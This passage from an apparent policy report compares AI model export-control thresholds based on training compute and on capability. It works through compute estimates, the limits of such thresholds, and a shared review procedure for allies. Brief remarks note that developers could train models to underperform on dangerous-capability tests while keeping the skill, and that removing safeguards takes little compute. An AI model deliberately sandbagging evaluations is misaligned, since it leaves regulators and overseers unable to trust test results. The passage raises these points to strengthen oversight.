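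Companies already have to register before they sell or license the listed technologies abroad, or come under foreign control. They must state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. The requirement took effect on 16 October and includes exports then under way. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. The consultation closed on 15 November, and registration continues until the ministries issue a final list, which they do not appear to have done by early December.

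### A model that falls between the rules

For a language model, a common estimate of training compute is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Active parameters are the ones a model uses to process a given token. Many large models are divided into parts and use only a few of them for each token. In training, each active parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to correct the model.

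Suppose a company trains a model with 2.2 trillion parameters, 200 billion of them active, on 40 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 4.8 × 10^25 operations.

| Rule | Does it catch the model? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, at 4.8 times the limit |
| Former US control on weights | No, at 48 per cent of the limit |
| California and New York | No, for the same reason |
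| China's draft, by compute | No |
| China's draft, by size | Yes, at 1.1 times the limit |

An official could check the developer's figure against the capacity of its data centre. The 20,000 chips in the earlier Polish example, running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, would need about ten weeks to do that much computation. If the company had used them for six months, the official would have good reason to ask what else it had used them for.

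The result depends on definitions. Putting all 2.2 trillion parameters into the formula would give 5.3 × 10^26, which is above every limit in the table. If the company cut the total to 1.9 trillion while keeping 200 billion active, the model's compute would stay the same but it would fall outside the Chinese size test, perhaps with very little loss of performance.

LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active. If Meituan had also trained it on 40 trillion tokens, training would have taken about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, slightly above the European threshold and far below the Chinese one. The model could then meet only one of the draft's three tests, the ranking.

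### How compute limits go out of date

Developers keep getting the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed halves every year, a dangerous skill that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026 and about 6 × 10^24 in 2027, below even the European limit. Belfield accepts that better algorithms would weaken his case for compute thresholds, as would training spread across many sites, which is harder to detect.

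Meanwhile, the biggest training runs have grown. Belfield gives GPT-4's training compute as 2 × 10^25 operations and in 2024 thought a run of 2 × 10^29 was possible by 2030, which would be 2,000 times the American limit. A fixed threshold can therefore miss small, efficient models while covering more and more large ones that no longer stand out. Raising the threshold fixes the second problem but makes the first worse.

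Training a small model on a stronger model's output saves even more computing. Training a model with 30 billion active parameters on 5 trillion tokens written by the 200-billion-parameter model in the example would take about 9 × 10^23 operations. The EU also counts the computing used to produce artificial training data, which would add about 2 × 10^24. The total would still be less than a third of the European limit, although the small model may have acquired some of the larger one's dangerous skills.

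A model can cross the threshold after it has been exported. If a developer exports a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and the buyer adds 2 × 10^25, the total passes 10^26 when the exporting government can no longer refuse a licence. California's law counts later training, but that doesn't help an official who has to decide before the training happens. The former US control partly addressed this by also covering some models trained or fine-tuned abroad.

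Some changes to a model use too little computing for any sensible limit to detect. Removing a model's safeguards, for example, barely changes the total computing used to train it, but can make the model much more dangerous.

Customers can also get more from a model by using more compute when they run it. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a million tokens of reasoning by the model in the example would take 4 × 10^17 operations. A hundred attempts to break into a network, each using a million tokens, would still take less than a millionth of the compute used to train the model. UK AISI's tests showed that token limits matter for newer agents, so two buyers can get quite different capabilities from the same weights, depending on how many chips they own. Officials who license the weights should therefore also ask about the buyer's chips.

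Compute is still useful for screening, because a developer that plans an unusually large run is likely to produce one of the strongest models, and a government can learn of the plan before training starts. But the 10^26 threshold is a poor basis for deciding which models are safe to export.

### Testing for capability

A capability threshold avoids most of these problems because it measures what governments worry about. If a small model can break into a company network, it doesn't matter how little compute was used to train it. But capability is hard to measure well enough to support a legal decision, particularly as institutes have obtained different scores for the same model.

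Random error is a problem even when everyone uses the same method. ExploitBench, the hacking test that British and American institutes gave Kimi K3, has 41 tasks. If each were marked pass or fail, a score of 32 per cent would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A licence limit of 30 per cent therefore could not reliably separate Kimi K3 from GLM-5.2, which scored 24 per cent. Cutting the margin to three points would take roughly 900 comparable tasks, and good hacking tasks take a long time to write. Governments could instead choose a limit that is harder to reach by luck, such as completing a whole simulated attack several times.

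Unlike a compute limit, the tests may also have to stay secret. Publishing them could reveal weapons knowledge and let a developer train a model to answer the questions badly without removing the underlying skill.

Washington chose to keep the tests under its June 2026 executive order secret. Allies can't adopt a threshold they aren't allowed to see, and developers outside the scheme can't tell how close their models are to it. Governments could publish the kind of skill they test for, how much help the model gets and what happens if it succeeds, while showing the questions only to security-cleared staff from partner governments.

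### What the Five Eyes ministers agreed

The Five Eyes countries are a natural group to share such tests. Their home affairs and security ministers met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026, with the United States taking part. According to their communiqué (Five Country Ministerial, 2026), they discussed "characteristics of an artificial intelligence model that may require additional government scrutiny". They did not list any characteristics, set a numerical threshold or promise to agree on one.

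They committed more firmly to working with industry, including on "timely access to frontier models" for secure innovation and cybersecurity. They also compared lessons from national exercises that rehearsed AI emergencies. It is encouraging that the five governments are discussing what should trigger a review, two months after Washington cut off its allies without publishing any criteria. But interior ministers do not usually run export licensing, so trade officials would have to turn any list into rules.

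### One number or a shared procedure

Companies can plan around a single compute limit, and a government can't easily bend it to favour its own industry. In the earlier example of countries A and B, B could agree to the same capability tests as A and then interpret every borderline result in its own company's favour. That would be harder with a compute limit, because a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations exceeds a limit of 10^26 in both countries.

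The consistency of a common threshold is often worth having for chips, because a chip's processing speed is close to what governments want to control. For models, a common number would often lead allies to wrong decisions, and it wouldn't guarantee that they all made the same ones. The former American control and the Chinese draft both use the figure of 10^26, but they treat published weights differently, and neither would have covered the foreign access that Washington cut off in June.

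Allies would do better to agree on a procedure that uses compute only to start a review:

1. A developer notifies its government before a training run above an agreed level of compute.
2. Any member can ask for a review of a smaller model if it has evidence of a dangerous ability.
3. An institute that the members trust tests the finished model, with and without its safeguards, and again after major changes.
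4. Each government makes its own licensing decision and tells the others its reasons.
5. Members revise the compute level every year and the tests more often.

The EU already has something close to the first two steps. Members could begin with different compute thresholds. If the EU kept 10^25 and Britain chose 10^26, only the EU would review the model in the worked example, but the Commission could alert Britain and share the results. The difference would be much more harmful if exports depended directly on the thresholds, because the developer could then ship the model from Britain untested.

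A common threshold would still save companies trouble, and 10^25 operations is the better starting point because it is already law in the EU and would catch more of the risky models that are trained efficiently. It would cover more developers, but notification costs little compared with a training run of that size. Full testing costs far more, so institutes could begin with light tests, as France's institute suggests.

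The procedure depends on governments telling each other why they approved an export. COCOM members could veto one another's sales, a power that Wassenaar members lack. Few governments, least of all the United States, would accept a veto over their AI companies today. A duty to give reasons is weaker, but if B kept approving models that had failed the shared tests, A would find out and could withdraw B's easier access to chips.
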